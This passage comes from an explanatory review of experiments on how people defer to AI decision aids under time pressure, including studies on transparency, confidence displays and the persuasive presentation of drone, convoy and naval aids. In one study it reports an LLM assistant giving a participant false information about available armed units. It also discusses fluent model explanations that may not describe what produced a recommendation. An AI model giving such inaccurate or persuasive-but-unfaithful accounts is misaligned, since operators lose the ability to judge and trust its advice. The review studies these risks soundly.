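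Experts abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one from the AI at a rate of about 7 per cent. The time limit did not make this more frequent, but it did make the resulting errors larger, and the experts' final estimates moved closer to the AI's.

Researchers often express such movement as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

An expert who first says 40 per cent, sees an AI estimate of 60 and settles on 50 has moved halfway to the AI's estimate, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues fitted a statistical model based on a similar idea and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did. The AI's influence grew under the time limit, but the expert's own estimate still counted for slightly more.

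Giving advice more weight when hurried can be sensible. Suppose the expert's errors and the AI's are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low. If h² is the variance of the expert's errors (their average squared size) and a² is the variance of the AI's, the weight that minimises the error of the combined estimate is

h² / (h² + a²)

If the expert and the AI are equally accurate, the best weight to give the AI's advice is 0.5. If a time limit doubles the variance of the expert's errors and doesn't affect the AI, the best weight rises to about 0.67. An expert who raised the weight from 0.5 to 0.6 under the limit would be relying on the AI more than before, but still too little.

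Some of the extra reliance in the pathology study was probably useful, since AI support reduced the harm that time limits had done in the unaided round. But when AI advice led an expert to abandon a right answer, the new answer was further off under time pressure. Experts relied on the AI less if they had more experience or had been more confident in their unaided answers. This is somewhat reassuring for armed forces with experienced staff, though estimating cell counts is very different from judging a radar contact.

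### Cadets deciding whether to attack

Salatino and colleagues tested 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels under much shorter deadlines. Participants played drone operators and had to decide whether to attack a group of enemies, with 15 seconds in some blocks of trials and 4 seconds in others. In some blocks, they saw an AI recommendation after reviewing the scenario and before deciding. The researchers expected time pressure to make participants rely more on the AI and so change their decisions.

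This was not apparent in the decisions to attack, where the kind of scenario was the only factor with a reported effect. Participants attacked in 95.8 per cent of the scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 1.8 per cent of those where it was clearly wrong, and about 60 per cent of those that posed a moral dilemma.

The AI may still have influenced participants, because the researchers counted attacks, not agreement with the AI. If the AI recommended attacking in 60 per cent of the dilemmas, a participant who always obeyed it would attack as often as one who ignored it but also attacked in 60 per cent, though not necessarily in the same ones.

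Participants did, however, feel less responsible with the AI. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 75.2 without it and 69.1 with it. Ratings were also lower when participants had 4 seconds to decide (70.8) than when they had 15 (73.3), and time pressure had the largest effect in the moral dilemmas. Salatino and colleagues take the effect of time pressure as support for the idea that haste may lead to over-reliance. That seems too strong, because people may feel less responsible for any decision they had to rush, whether or not a machine advised them. Feeling less responsible matters for ethics and perhaps for discipline, but it does not show that anyone accepted bad advice.

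### An assistant that took attention away

Experiments with several tasks at once test Parasuraman and Manzey's account more directly. In one, by the training company CAE and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, attention shifted in the opposite direction to the one Parasuraman and Manzey described.

In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) asked ten CAE employees with no military experience to protect a simulated industrial site. They could send a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit or an emergency vehicle to investigate each threat and then resolve it. Some threats were real attacks, and others were false alarms or lost civilians. In the low-demand sessions, five threats appeared one after another over ten minutes. The high-demand sessions had fourteen threats,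 and several could be active at once.

In half the sessions, participants had an assistant built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of software behind chatbots. It followed events in the simulation, wrote a suggested next step and answered typed questions. Participants could ignore it.

| Average per session | Low demand, no assistant | Low demand, assistant | High demand, no assistant | High demand, assistant |
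|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Threats resolved | 80.0% | 76.0% | 42.1% | 41.4% |
| Seconds looking at the simulation | 362.5 | 269.1 | 386.3 | 312.3 |
| Seconds looking at event messages | 112.7 | 73.6 | 92.3 | 64.7 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 38.6 | 50.9 | 65.9 | 70.7 |

Under high demand, participants investigated 83.6 per cent of threats without the assistant and 67.1 per cent with it, a drop of about two threats in fourteen. Eye-tracking data suggest this was because participants spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant, which took time away from watching the site and reading the messages about threats. In a high-demand session, they looked at the simulation for 74 seconds less when the assistant was running.

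Participants gained little from the assistant. They resolved about the same share of threats with it as without it, and asked it an average of only about one substantial question per session. The assistant wrote in full sentences, which take time to read. Participants felt significantly more time pressure when they had it. Their overall workload scores were also higher, though with ten people that difference could be chance.

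In Parasuraman and Manzey's account, an operator neglects the aid to keep up with her other tasks. These participants did the opposite, neglecting their main task to keep up with the aid. Both are problems of divided attention, but the participants' problem has nothing to do with trusting a machine too much.

Participants' trust in the assistant also fell as they got busier, from 70.0 under low demand to 52.5 under high demand. Their ratings of its reliability and competence fell from 79.5 to 62.0. Price and colleagues did not measure how often participants accepted the assistant's advice, right or wrong, so the lower ratings do not establish that busy participants deferred to it less. Some of the information it gave was false. For example, one participant was told that more armed units were available when there was only one. It is unknown whether anyone acted on such mistakes, so the experiment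 cannot show whether load increased over-reliance.

The researchers caution that the participants were novices, the interface was unrefined, and the task may have been too simple for advice to be of much use. The models, which included GPT-4o, are also well behind current ones. A better model might give better advice, but operators would still need time to read it.

### Pilots whose trust did not predict their behaviour

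Trust scores were a poor guide to behaviour in a US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory study, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025). The study tested 17 Army aviators with an average of almost 2,200 flight hours. In four trials of about five minutes each, the aviators tracked a target, managed resources, monitored aircraft systems and handled radio communications at the same time.

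Automation could take over any of the four tasks. The aviators could switch it on at their own initiative, which Ranes and colleagues call delegation, or in response to a prompt that appeared when their performance dropped, which Ranes and colleagues call compliance. The automation does the work instead of recommending what to do, so it is not quite a decision aid, but an aviator still has to decide how far to rely on it when busy.

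Neither the aviators' general tendency to trust automation nor their trust in this system after each trial predicted how much they used it. Use depended more on the task. They delegated resource management in 59 of 68 cases and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. Resource management and tracking both need continual adjustment, so delegating them saves the most effort.

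Workload predicted whether aviators followed the prompts, with ratings averaging 20.8 where they complied and 15.9 where they did not. This supports the idea that busy people, even experienced pilots, take the help they are offered. But the prompts appeared when performance was already slipping, so accepting them was often a good idea. Using the automation for an extra 10 per cent of the time was associated with a gain of about one point in task score.

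More worryingly, the aviators used the automation as much in the half of the trials where it was 70 per cent reliable as in the half where it was 90 per cent reliable. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels may have seemed good enough. Five minutes is also very little time to notice the difference while doing four things at once. If operators in the field are as slow to notice, they will keep using an aid at the same rate after an enemy has degraded it.

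The aviators' workload ratings were also no lower when they used the automation more, possibly because they kept monitoring it. If so, they were not complacent, but the monitoring took effort that the automation was supposed to save.

### Soldiers who did better with an aid

*A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Trade-Offs in Human-Autonomy Teams* (Mullins and Fiore, 2025) reports a more favourable result. Two teams of 14 American soldiers each fought ten simulated missions over five days, driving and firing from crewed and robotic vehicles. In half the missions, a decision-support system alerted them when it might be useful to switch tasks or change formation, and a tasking tool let them pass jobs to one another.

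Mullins and Fiore compared performance with workload by calculating a score they call cognitive efficiency:

efficiency = standardised performance − standardised workload

Performance was how quickly the team finished the mission, and workload was its NASA-TLX score without the question about performance. Standardising puts both on a common scale, where zero is average and one unit is one standard deviation. A team gains one point on the combined score if it finishes one standard deviation faster with the same workload, or takes the same time but finds the work one standard deviation easier.

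Efficiency rose with the decision-support system, from −0.27 to −0.07 in one team and from −0.70 to 0.00 in the other. The soldiers in the second team knew each other less well. The alerts may have made up for coordination habits that the first team had and the second lacked, but two teams are too few to be sure. Drivers and gunners benefited about equally, and commanders much less. The soldiers also used more words that express thought or insight when they had the system, so their language gave no sign that they had stopped thinking.

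Still, the efficiency score can't reveal over-reliance. A team that follows every alert without checking may finish sooner and report less workload, and its score will rise as long as the alerts are good. To detect over-reliance, researchers would need to run a mission in which the system gives bad alerts and count how many the soldiers follow.

### The time it takes to use advice

These soldiers and the CAE employees were all busy and had software to help them, but only the soldiers did better with it. The soldiers had ten missions in which to learn their roles, while each employee had a single session of up to 90 minutes. The kind of help probably mattered as well. A cue to switch tasks is quick to understand and can relieve someone of a job, whereas a paragraph of advice adds to their work.

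A rough calculation suggests how the same pressure could cause deference in one experiment and neglect of the aid in another. Let m be the time an operator needs to decide without help, r the time she needs to read the advice, and v the time she needs to verify it. Using the aid with care saves time only if

r + v < m

Suppose an operator needs 10 seconds to decide alone. If an aid labels a contact "hostile", and the label takes her 1 second to read and 6 to verify, the aid saves her 3 seconds. If she has only 5 seconds, she can read the label but can't finish checking it, and she may well accept it. A paragraph from an AI assistant might take 8 seconds to read. With only 5 seconds, she will probably either ignore it and decide as best she can, or run out of time reading it and decide nothing.

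This explanation fits the experiments reasonably well. In the drone task used by Rice and colleagues, the aid's advice was presumably quick to read, and time pressure increased dependence on it. In the CAE experiment, the advice was slow to read, and participants who kept looking at it investigated fewer threats. The explanation is tentative because the experiments also differed in many other ways, and nobody has yet varied both the length of the advice and the deadline in one of these tasks.

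The calculation also shows how deadlines and extra tasks can have similar results for different reasons. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports that concurrent tasks reduce the accuracy of automation use, as time pressure does, and that displaying more of an aid's reasoning does not make up for either. A deadline stops the operator's checking at the same point for every recommendation. With extra tasks, the operator can choose what to neglect, and may check the recommendations that look most dangerous and accept the rest unchecked. Averaging errors over all recommendations would hide this difference, so a better test would count errors separately for recommendations with serious and with minor consequences.

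### Separating deference from lost accuracy

An experiment could separate the effect of haste on judgement from its effect on reliance by having the same people do the task with and without an aid, at a normal and a hurried pace. The unaided trials would show how much haste alone harms judgement, and the aided trials would show whether it also makes people accept more of the aid's advice, both right and wrong.

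Studies would be more informative if participants also answered before seeing the advice, as the West Point cadets did. Suppose that unhurried participants abandon 10 of 100 right answers when the aid is wrong, and fix 50 of 100 wrong answers when it is right. If a deadline raises these figures to 20 and 70, participants have become more deferential. If it changes them to 20 and 30, participants have mainly become worse at recognising good advice. A study that reported only the rise from 10 to 20 could not distinguish these two effects.

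Collecting a first answer takes time, which interferes with an experiment on time pressure. If a cadet has 4 seconds to decide, asking for two decisions would change the task completely. Rosbach and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting the two answers two weeks apart, but people do not always give the same answer twice. Some of the pathologists might have changed a correct estimate even without the AI. A comparison group that did the task twice without the AI would show how often that happens.

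Experimenters should also count expired deadlines separately from decisions to accept. Parasuraman and Manzey's account treats approving advice without checking it as the worrying habit, and eye tracking can detect this even in a session where the aid makes no mistakes.

Even a clear rise in deference would not show whether operators defer too much, because that depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Baker, the deferential operator in the earlier invented example, had a response bias of −1.40 under load. If all mistakes were equally bad, his best value would be about −1.24, so he was only slightly too willing to accept recommendations. But if approving a wrong recommendation were four times as bad as rejecting a right one, the best value would be zero, and Baker would be far too deferential.

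## What happens when the system shows or hides its reasons

A hurried operator might check advice more quickly if the decision aid displayed its reasons. Researchers use the term "transparency" for how far a decision aid shows its purpose, reasons and expected results.

On average, transparency seems to help. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, cite a meta-analysis in which transparency considerably improved the accuracy of people working with automation. It also made them depend on the automation more, which helps only when the automation is right.

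### Three levels of transparency

Many defence experiments use the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, traces it partly to Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is around her, understands what it means, and then predicts what will happen next. Chen's model lists what a decision aid should display to support each step. Level 1 is the aid's purpose and what it proposes, level 2 is its reasons, and level 3 is the outcome it projects, including how likely the plan is to succeed. Each level normally includes the information from the levels below it.

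In an invented mission, an aid must recommend either a drone or a ground vehicle to search an area, and travel time matters far more than anything else. Based on the map, the drone needs 24 minutes and the ground vehicle 36. A thunderstorm on the drone's path will add 14 minutes, for a total of 38, so the ground vehicle is the better choice. The aid mistakenly adds only 10 minutes for the storm, gets 34 and recommends the drone.

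| Level | What the display adds | How the operator can find the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | "Plan A: drone", and how much travel time counts | Work out both travel times from the map |
| 2. Reasons | The aid's totals: drone 34 minutes, ground vehicle 36 | Work out the drone's time and compare it with 34 |
| 3. Projected outcome | The storm's predicted effect: 24 minutes plus 10 | Compare the 10 with the 14 on the map |

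The map contains the raw data at every level of transparency, so an operator with enough time could always catch the mistake. With a more transparent display, the operator only has to compare two numbers instead of doing the full calculation.

The boundary between levels 2 and 3 is unclear. The calculation behind a total looks like a reason, which would make it level 2, but researchers at the University of Western Australia, who use displays much like this one, class it as level 3 because it includes the storm's predicted effect. "High transparency" may therefore mean quite different things in different studies.

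### Accepting more of the right advice

The Western Australian group has produced some of the clearest evidence that showing reasons helps. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave 193 people, mainly students, 120 missions each. The aid was 65 per cent reliable for half the participants and 90 per cent reliable for the rest. Within each half, some saw only the aid's totals (level 2) and others also saw the sums behind them (level 3).

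Participants had to choose a vehicle and judge whether the aid's information was accurate, because the aid sometimes made an error but still recommended the right vehicle. When the recommendation was right, those who saw the calculations behind the totals got both answers right 94 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for those who saw only the totals. People who saw only the totals did worse with the less reliable aid, but the aid's reliability made no significant difference for those who saw the calculations.

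Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency prevented the under-reliance that an unreliable aid can cause, but their strict scoring makes this less certain. A participant who accepted the right vehicle but overlooked a harmless error counted as having failed, and the less reliable aid presumably made more harmless errors. Some of the apparent under-reliance may therefore have been a failure to notice harmless errors.

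Seeing the sums did not help people reject wrong advice. Participants who saw them accepted 24 per cent of the wrong recommendations from the 65 per cent reliable aid and 35 per cent from the 90 per cent reliable one. Participants who saw only totals accepted 33 per cent from the more reliable aid. The comparison is imprecise because that aid gave each participant at most 12 wrong recommendations, but it suggests that people examine displayed reasons less closely when an aid is usually right, which is how Gegoff and colleagues interpret the result.

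*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, described earlier, had a similar result. In that experiment, 131 students used an aid that was 75 per cent reliable. Each student completed 100 missions with a level 1 display and 100 with a display that combined all three levels.

| Average result | Level 1 only | All three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 28% | 27% |
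| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Response bias, c | −0.25 | −0.39 |

These rates imply about 82 or 83 correct decisions per 100 missions with the simpler display and 86 or 87 with the fuller one. Nearly all the gain came from students accepting good advice they would otherwise have rejected. In 20 practice missions without an aid, the same students had been right about 83 per cent of the time. The aid therefore seems to have added very little when it did not show its reasons, although students might have improved with practice anyway.

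Students accepted no more of the wrong advice than before, so their stronger lean towards agreeing with the aid does not appear to be growing over-reliance. If all mistakes were equally serious, the best value of c with the fuller display would have been about −0.51, so on average students were still slightly too reluctant to agree.

Some researchers suspect that the recommendation itself is the problem, and that people might study the aid's analysis more carefully and decide better if it didn't name a vehicle. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* with 142 students, who each completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. One group saw no analysis, another saw the totals, and a third saw the totals and the sums behind them. The recommendations were right 82.5 per cent of the time.

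Students chose the better vehicle in 89 per cent of missions with a recommendation and 85 per cent without one. When there was a recommendation, students who also saw some analysis were more accurate than those who saw none. Without a recommendation, the analysis made no detectable difference. However, a direct test found no significant difference in the benefit of analysis between the two conditions, so these results do not establish that analysis works only alongside a recommendation.

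Without a recommendation, students correctly judged the analysis as accurate or inaccurate 94 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent when they had one. This very small gain in scrutiny came with a four-point loss in accuracy, so hiding the recommendation was a poor way to make people think, at least in this task.

All three experiments used much the same task and gave participants no other work to do at the same time. They are good evidence that a well-designed display can reduce under-reliance, but they don't show that it reduces over-reliance.

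### Rejecting wrong advice on a convoy route

In an experiment at the US Army Research Laboratory, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017, *Agent Reasoning Transparency*) asked 60 people to supervise a convoy of a crewed vehicle, a drone and an uncrewed ground vehicle as it crossed a simulated town. An aid called RoboLeader suggested 18 detours over three missions, and six of the suggestions were wrong. Participants also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer questions from their command.

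Icons on the map marked possible dangers on the planned route, and messages from command reported whether each danger was real or had cleared. An attentive participant could therefore recognise every wrong suggestion without an explanation from RoboLeader. One group received only the suggestion to change route. A second also received a reason, such as a possible roadside bomb, and a third received the reason and the number of hours since the report came in.

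In a second experiment, with 60 new participants, the map also showed dangers on the proposed detour. RoboLeader's explanations were longer, listing the events on both routes and how much weight each event had in the recommendation.

| Average per person | No reason | Reason | Reason and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: wrong suggestions accepted, of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| First experiment: correct decisions, of 18 | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
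| Second experiment: wrong suggestions accepted, of 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Second experiment: correct decisions, of 18 | 13.2 | 13.3 | 13.4 |

In the first experiment, giving a short reason cut the acceptance of wrong suggestions by almost two-thirds, without making participants significantly more likely to reject right ones. The reason probably worked by directing them to the relevant message. For example, someone who reads that RoboLeader made a suggestion because of a bomb can recall whether command has reported that the bomb is gone.

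Adding the age of the report undid most of this benefit. Wright and colleagues had hoped it would make people question old information, but they think it created ambiguity instead, which encouraged people to defer to RoboLeader. Participants may well have wondered how much a four-hour-old report should count, with no obvious way to decide.

In the second experiment, showing the system's reasons made no significant difference. Participants accepted few wrong suggestions even without them, and Wright and colleagues infer that reasons matter less when operators know more about their surroundings. But the scores also imply that participants rejected three or four of the 12 right suggestions, compared with about one in the first experiment.

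Signal detection measures, calculated roughly from the group averages, help to explain this. In the first experiment, giving a reason raised sensitivity from about 1.4 to 2.2, so people became better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. When RoboLeader gave no reason, the fuller map in the second experiment left sensitivity at about 1.4 but moved response bias from −0.8 to 0.2, which means people with the fuller map were more willing to overrule RoboLeader whether it was right or wrong. A study that counted only how often people accepted wrong suggestions would have made the fuller map look about as good as the reason.

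The harm from extra detail in the first experiment fits a wider pattern. Bhaskara reviewed five early transparency studies, including versions of this research, and concluded that showing some of the system's reasoning generally improved performance, but showing more sometimes worsened it. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also cites a later experiment in which more transparency made people worse at distinguishing right advice from wrong, and more likely to accept wrong advice.

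### Numerical confidence

An aid could also display a confidence estimate with each recommendation. The results so far are disappointing, although this seems an ideal remedy for over-reliance because the operator could check only the doubtful cases.

In the experiment with 131 students, 67 saw a label with each recommendation showing whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They learned in training that these labels meant 90 and 60 per cent confidence. The labels were accurate, since in every 100 missions 45 of the 50 highly confident recommendations and 30 of the 50 somewhat confident ones were right.

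The students used the labels. When advice was labelled somewhat confident, they took longer to decide and accepted 26 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 36 per cent when it was labelled highly confident. But they also rejected more of the right advice when the label was less confident. Overall, they did no better than the 64 students who saw no labels, and the labels did not make the displayed reasons more useful.

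That result is less surprising than it looks. A student can use a confidence label to decide how readily to accept a recommendation, but the label doesn't help her find a mistake in it. Suppose her sensitivity is 1.9, close to the average in this experiment, and all mistakes are equally serious. With an aid that is 75 per cent reliable, she could be correct at most about 86 per cent of the time without labels, and about 88 per cent if she adjusted perfectly to them. Such a small gain could easily go undetected in an experiment. The students also did not adjust perfectly, as they should have been much more willing to accept the highly confident advice than they were.

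Pharmer and colleagues also found no benefit from showing confidence figures. In their simulation, 56 psychology students steered a ship to avoid collisions at sea, with advice from an aid called Caskade. Half of them saw a confidence percentage beside each recommendation. These students followed 61 per cent of Caskade's wrong recommendations, compared with 51 per cent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

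This was a weak test, however, because the percentages were badly calibrated.

| Difficulty of the situation | Confidence displayed | Turn recommendations that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 100% |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 73% |
| Difficult | 65–69% | 59% |

A student who saw 78 per cent had good reason to double-check advice that was in fact always right. The difference between 67 and 78 per cent also gave her little sense of how much riskier the difficult cases were.

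Confidence figures may be more useful in other settings. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes a study by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft could see a decision aid's changing confidence on a graph. These pilots showed less automation bias than those who knew only the aid's overall reliability. But many adopted a rule of always disagreeing with the aid when its confidence was low, even though its advice was sometimes right.

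### Reading time and checking time

Displayed reasons give an operator more to read, so they save time only if they shorten her checking by more than that.

In a 2025 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, students took an average of 14.2 seconds to make correct decisions with no analysis on display, 19.9 seconds with the aid's totals, and 15.7 seconds with the sums as well. The totals alone gave them something to check but no quick way to check it. Adding the sums made the display faster to use, even though it contained more information. The fuller display was also graphical, with a storm symbol and a number above a bar. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that other studies found less benefit partly because those studies used complicated graphics or written explanations.

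In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), participants could check an aid's advice with a calculator, but lost money each time they did. When the researchers put more money at stake in a decision, participants checked more often and rejected more wrong advice. A more transparent display made them check less but did not make their decisions more accurate.

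Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit because it spared participants the work of using the calculator. That is reasonable if the display gave them the information they would otherwise have used the calculator to get. But participants may also have used the calculator less because the display looked thorough, in which case they might be less likely to catch an unfamiliar error that the display did not reveal. Accuracy stayed steady, which is mildly reassuring but does not rule this out.

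Even useful reasons can take too much attention when an operator is handling several tasks at once. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested 24 US Army aviators on a set of simultaneous flight tasks like the one Ranes and colleagues used. Automation could take over some of the work when a computer model estimated that the aviator was overloaded. Some sessions used a transparent display that showed what the automation was doing and why, while others used an opaque display without this information.

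The transparent display increased the aviators' workload and made them worse at monitoring their systems. They also understood the situation and predicted what would happen next better with the opaque display, which is the opposite of what the three-level model would suggest. The most likely reason is that reading about the automation took time away from watching the aircraft, much as the language-model assistant in the earlier site-protection experiment drew people's eyes away from the site.

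The automation in this study performed tasks instead of giving advice, so the study does not show whether opaque displays would lead pilots to accept more wrong recommendations. It does suggest that the benefits found with students who had one task and plenty of time may not hold in a busy cockpit. Similarly, displayed reasons did not make up for the short deadlines in Tatasciore and Loft's experiment.

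Operators can also learn an aid's reasoning before they need it. In an earlier version of the collision-avoidance task, students often rejected Caskade's advice to turn left, because the collision rules they had learned favoured turning right. Pharmer and colleagues changed the software to take those rules into account and told a new group of 72 students about this before they began. These students followed correct advice to turn left 61 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent in the earlier version. They followed wrong advice 68 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent, although each student saw only four wrong recommendations.

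Explaining the rules in advance adds nothing to the screen, which makes it attractive for busy operators. However, this comparison cannot isolate its effect, because the two studies used different students and different software. Explaining the rules also does not help with an error specific to one case, such as a wrong figure for a particular storm.

### Reasons that inform and reasons that persuade

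Showing the reason for advice can make the advice more convincing without making it easier to judge. This seems to have happened in the naval task described in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023). The 126 participants, recruited online, each steered a ship among six others, one of which was hostile. The hostile ship was either "hunting" the participant's ship by closing in on it or "shadowing" it by copying its movements. Participants could make up to 35 moves to see how the other ships responded, then had to identify the hostile ship and its behaviour.

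After the first few moves, an aid highlighted the most suspicious ship. Half of the participants also saw a sentence explaining the choice, for example that Ship 2 had been shadowing them for 13 of the last 15 moves.

Participants were right 75 per cent of the time with the aid and only about half the time without it, though always following it would have made them right 87 per cent of the time. The explanation did not measurably improve their accuracy, but it raised their trust in the aid from 5.03 to 5.49 on a seven-point scale. When the aid was wrong, participants agreed with it in 74 per cent of cases with the explanation and 68 per cent without it. That difference could easily be chance, so the evidence that the explanation persuaded participants comes from what they said about the aid rather than from their decisions.

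Participants paused for longer when the explanation first appeared, which shows that they read it. It may have told them only what they could already see, since once they had picked the right ship, they identified its behaviour correctly 93 per cent of the time with or without the explanation. Patton and colleagues also suggest that keeping track of six moving ships left people too little mental capacity to use it.

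The display also gave no figure for the runner-up, so a participant could not tell from it whether the aid had narrowly chosen the wrong ship. A match on 13 of 15 moves is weaker evidence if another ship matched on 12. To help an operator find mistakes, a reason has to include something that could count against the advice.

Probability theory makes the distinction more precise. An operator who sees a reason that looks sound should update her belief in the advice as follows:

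odds after seeing the reason = odds before × (chance the reason looks sound if the advice is right) / (chance it looks sound if the advice is wrong)

Suppose an aid makes 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong, and the operator accepts only those whose reasons look sound to her. In both invented cases below, the reasons look sound for 76 of the 80 right recommendations.

| | Reasons that expose errors | Reasons that only persuade |
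|---|---|---|
| Reason looks sound, advice right | 76 | 76 |
| Reason looks sound, advice wrong | 8 | 19 |
| Odds that advice with a sound-looking reason is right | 9.5 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 88 | 77 |

Before an operator sees any reasons, the odds that a recommendation is right are 4 to 1. If the reasons help her spot errors, the odds rise to 9.5 to 1 when the reasons look sound. If the reasons look equally good whether the advice is right or wrong, the odds stay at 4 to 1, and she is mistaken if she feels more confident after reading them. In that case she also makes three fewer correct decisions than if she had accepted everything, because she rejects a few good recommendations whose reasons happen to be unconvincing.

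The sums in the vehicle task and the short reasons in the first convoy experiment are closer to the first column, because participants could compare them with the map or with messages from command. The sentence about the hostile ship is closer to the second column. Even checkable reasons help only if someone checks them, which may be why students who could see the sums still accepted about a third of the more reliable aid's errors.

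Trust ratings are a poor way to tell the two kinds of reason apart. The sentence about the hostile ship raised trust without improving accuracy. In the first convoy experiment, the group that caught the most errors gave RoboLeader the lowest average ratings for trust and usability. If an armed force chose the display its operators liked best, it might well choose the more persuasive one.

### Explanations written by a language model

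Many newer decision aids use language models, which can write a fluent explanation for almost any recommendation. The way these explanations are produced differs in an important way from how the displays in these experiments were produced, so they are not simply a more readable version of those displays.

In the vehicle experiments, the display showed the figures behind the recommendation, and the researchers designed it so that every consequential error left a visible trace. If the aid left a storm out of its calculations, for example, the storm's symbol was missing from the graph. A language model's explanation, by contrast, is itself generated text, and nothing guarantees that it describes what produced the recommendation. It may omit the most important factor, or give good reasons for a recommendation that had a poor basis.

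Omissions from an explanation could be especially dangerous in war. Bhaskara describes an example from the researcher Joseph Lyons, in which a robot combines satellite images with data from ground sensors to locate emergencies. An operator who knows this can take over if the ground sensors have been compromised. But if a clear and accurate written explanation mentioned only the satellite images, she would have no reason to doubt the robot's advice.

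Written explanations can still be useful. RoboLeader's short written reasons worked because participants could compare them with other information. A language model's explanations could help in the same way if they included specific evidence. An analyst can check "This truck left a known missile depot at 04:10, according to drone footage", whereas "Several indicators are consistent with hostile activity" gives her nothing to look up, although it may sound more authoritative. The statement about the truck could still be false, so she needs access to the footage and time to watch it.

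It might be safer for conventional software to calculate the result and display the figures, with the language model only putting them into words. The operator could then check the figures directly and treat the text as a caption. This would work for choosing a vehicle by travel time and fuel use. It is harder when the language model itself makes the judgement, for instance by deciding which of hundreds of intelligence reports matter.

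None of these experiments tested a language model's explanations. The sentence in the hostile-ship task came from a fixed template, so its count of moves was always accurate.

A direct test would give operators the same right and wrong recommendations with no explanation, a structured display, a language model's explanation that cites evidence, or an equally fluent explanation that contains nothing they could check. If the uncheckable explanation made operators accept more of both the right and the wrong advice, they would be responding to fluency alone. If the explanation with evidence increased acceptance only when the advice was right, it would be helping operators tell right advice from wrong, as a good structured display does.

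## Authoritative presentation and military training

An explanation can make a decision aid's advice more convincing without giving the operator anything to check, and so can the way the aid is presented. It may come with a claim that its makers have tested it thoroughly. It may carry the label "AI", which some people take as a sign of accuracy, or give advice in a confident, humanlike manner. An institution may also endorse it, as when a commander tells staff that the aid is now standard equipment and that he expects them to use it.

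Experimenters have varied whether an aid is described as tested, whether it is labelled as AI, and how humanlike its manner is. None of the experiments below compared the same aid with and without a commander's endorsement, which may well be the kind of authority that matters most in an army.

### A robot that disagreed at random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the most alarming results. In the first of its two experiments, 135 American students each flew a simulated drone over 12 sites. At each site, they saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 650 milliseconds each. Four were marked with a tick for enemies and four with a tilde for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which one it had.

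To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. Each participant then gave an answer and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. A robot told them whether it agreed, and they answered again before either firing a missile or withdrawing. Never firing was not a safe choice, because participants knew that any enemies they spared would go on to kill civilians.

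About half of the students sat near a physical robot 1.75 metres tall, and the rest saw a life-size projection of it. Both versions gestured, changed expression and talked. The robot told participants that it could process images of this kind but might make mistakes, and that the decisions were up to them. It did not actually process the images. It disagreed with participants in half of the trials, whether they were right or wrong, and they never learned whose answers had been correct.

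Participants reversed 58.3 per cent of their identifications when the robot disagreed and almost none when it agreed. Their first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent, little better than chance, when the robot disagreed. In 61.9 per cent of these cases, their choice to fire or withdraw was the opposite of what their first answer implied.

The physical robot was no more persuasive than the projection, although participants rated it as slightly more intelligent. Holbrook and colleagues suspected that both versions were so humanlike that a physical body could add little. They therefore ran a second experiment online with 423 American adults and three on-screen robots. The first was the same humanoid, and the second was a faceless machine with cameras that spoke the same lines. The third was the same faceless machine, but it explained the task aloud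 and gave its verdicts only in a text box.

Participants reversed 67.9 per cent of their identifications when the humanoid disagreed with them, 68.9 per cent when the talking machine did and 65.1 per cent when the text box did. Accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. Humanlike conversation added three or four percentage points to a reversal rate that was already about two-thirds. The effect of a humanlike manner could be larger, because even the text-box machine had introduced itself in a human voice.

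### Trust in competence or deference to authority

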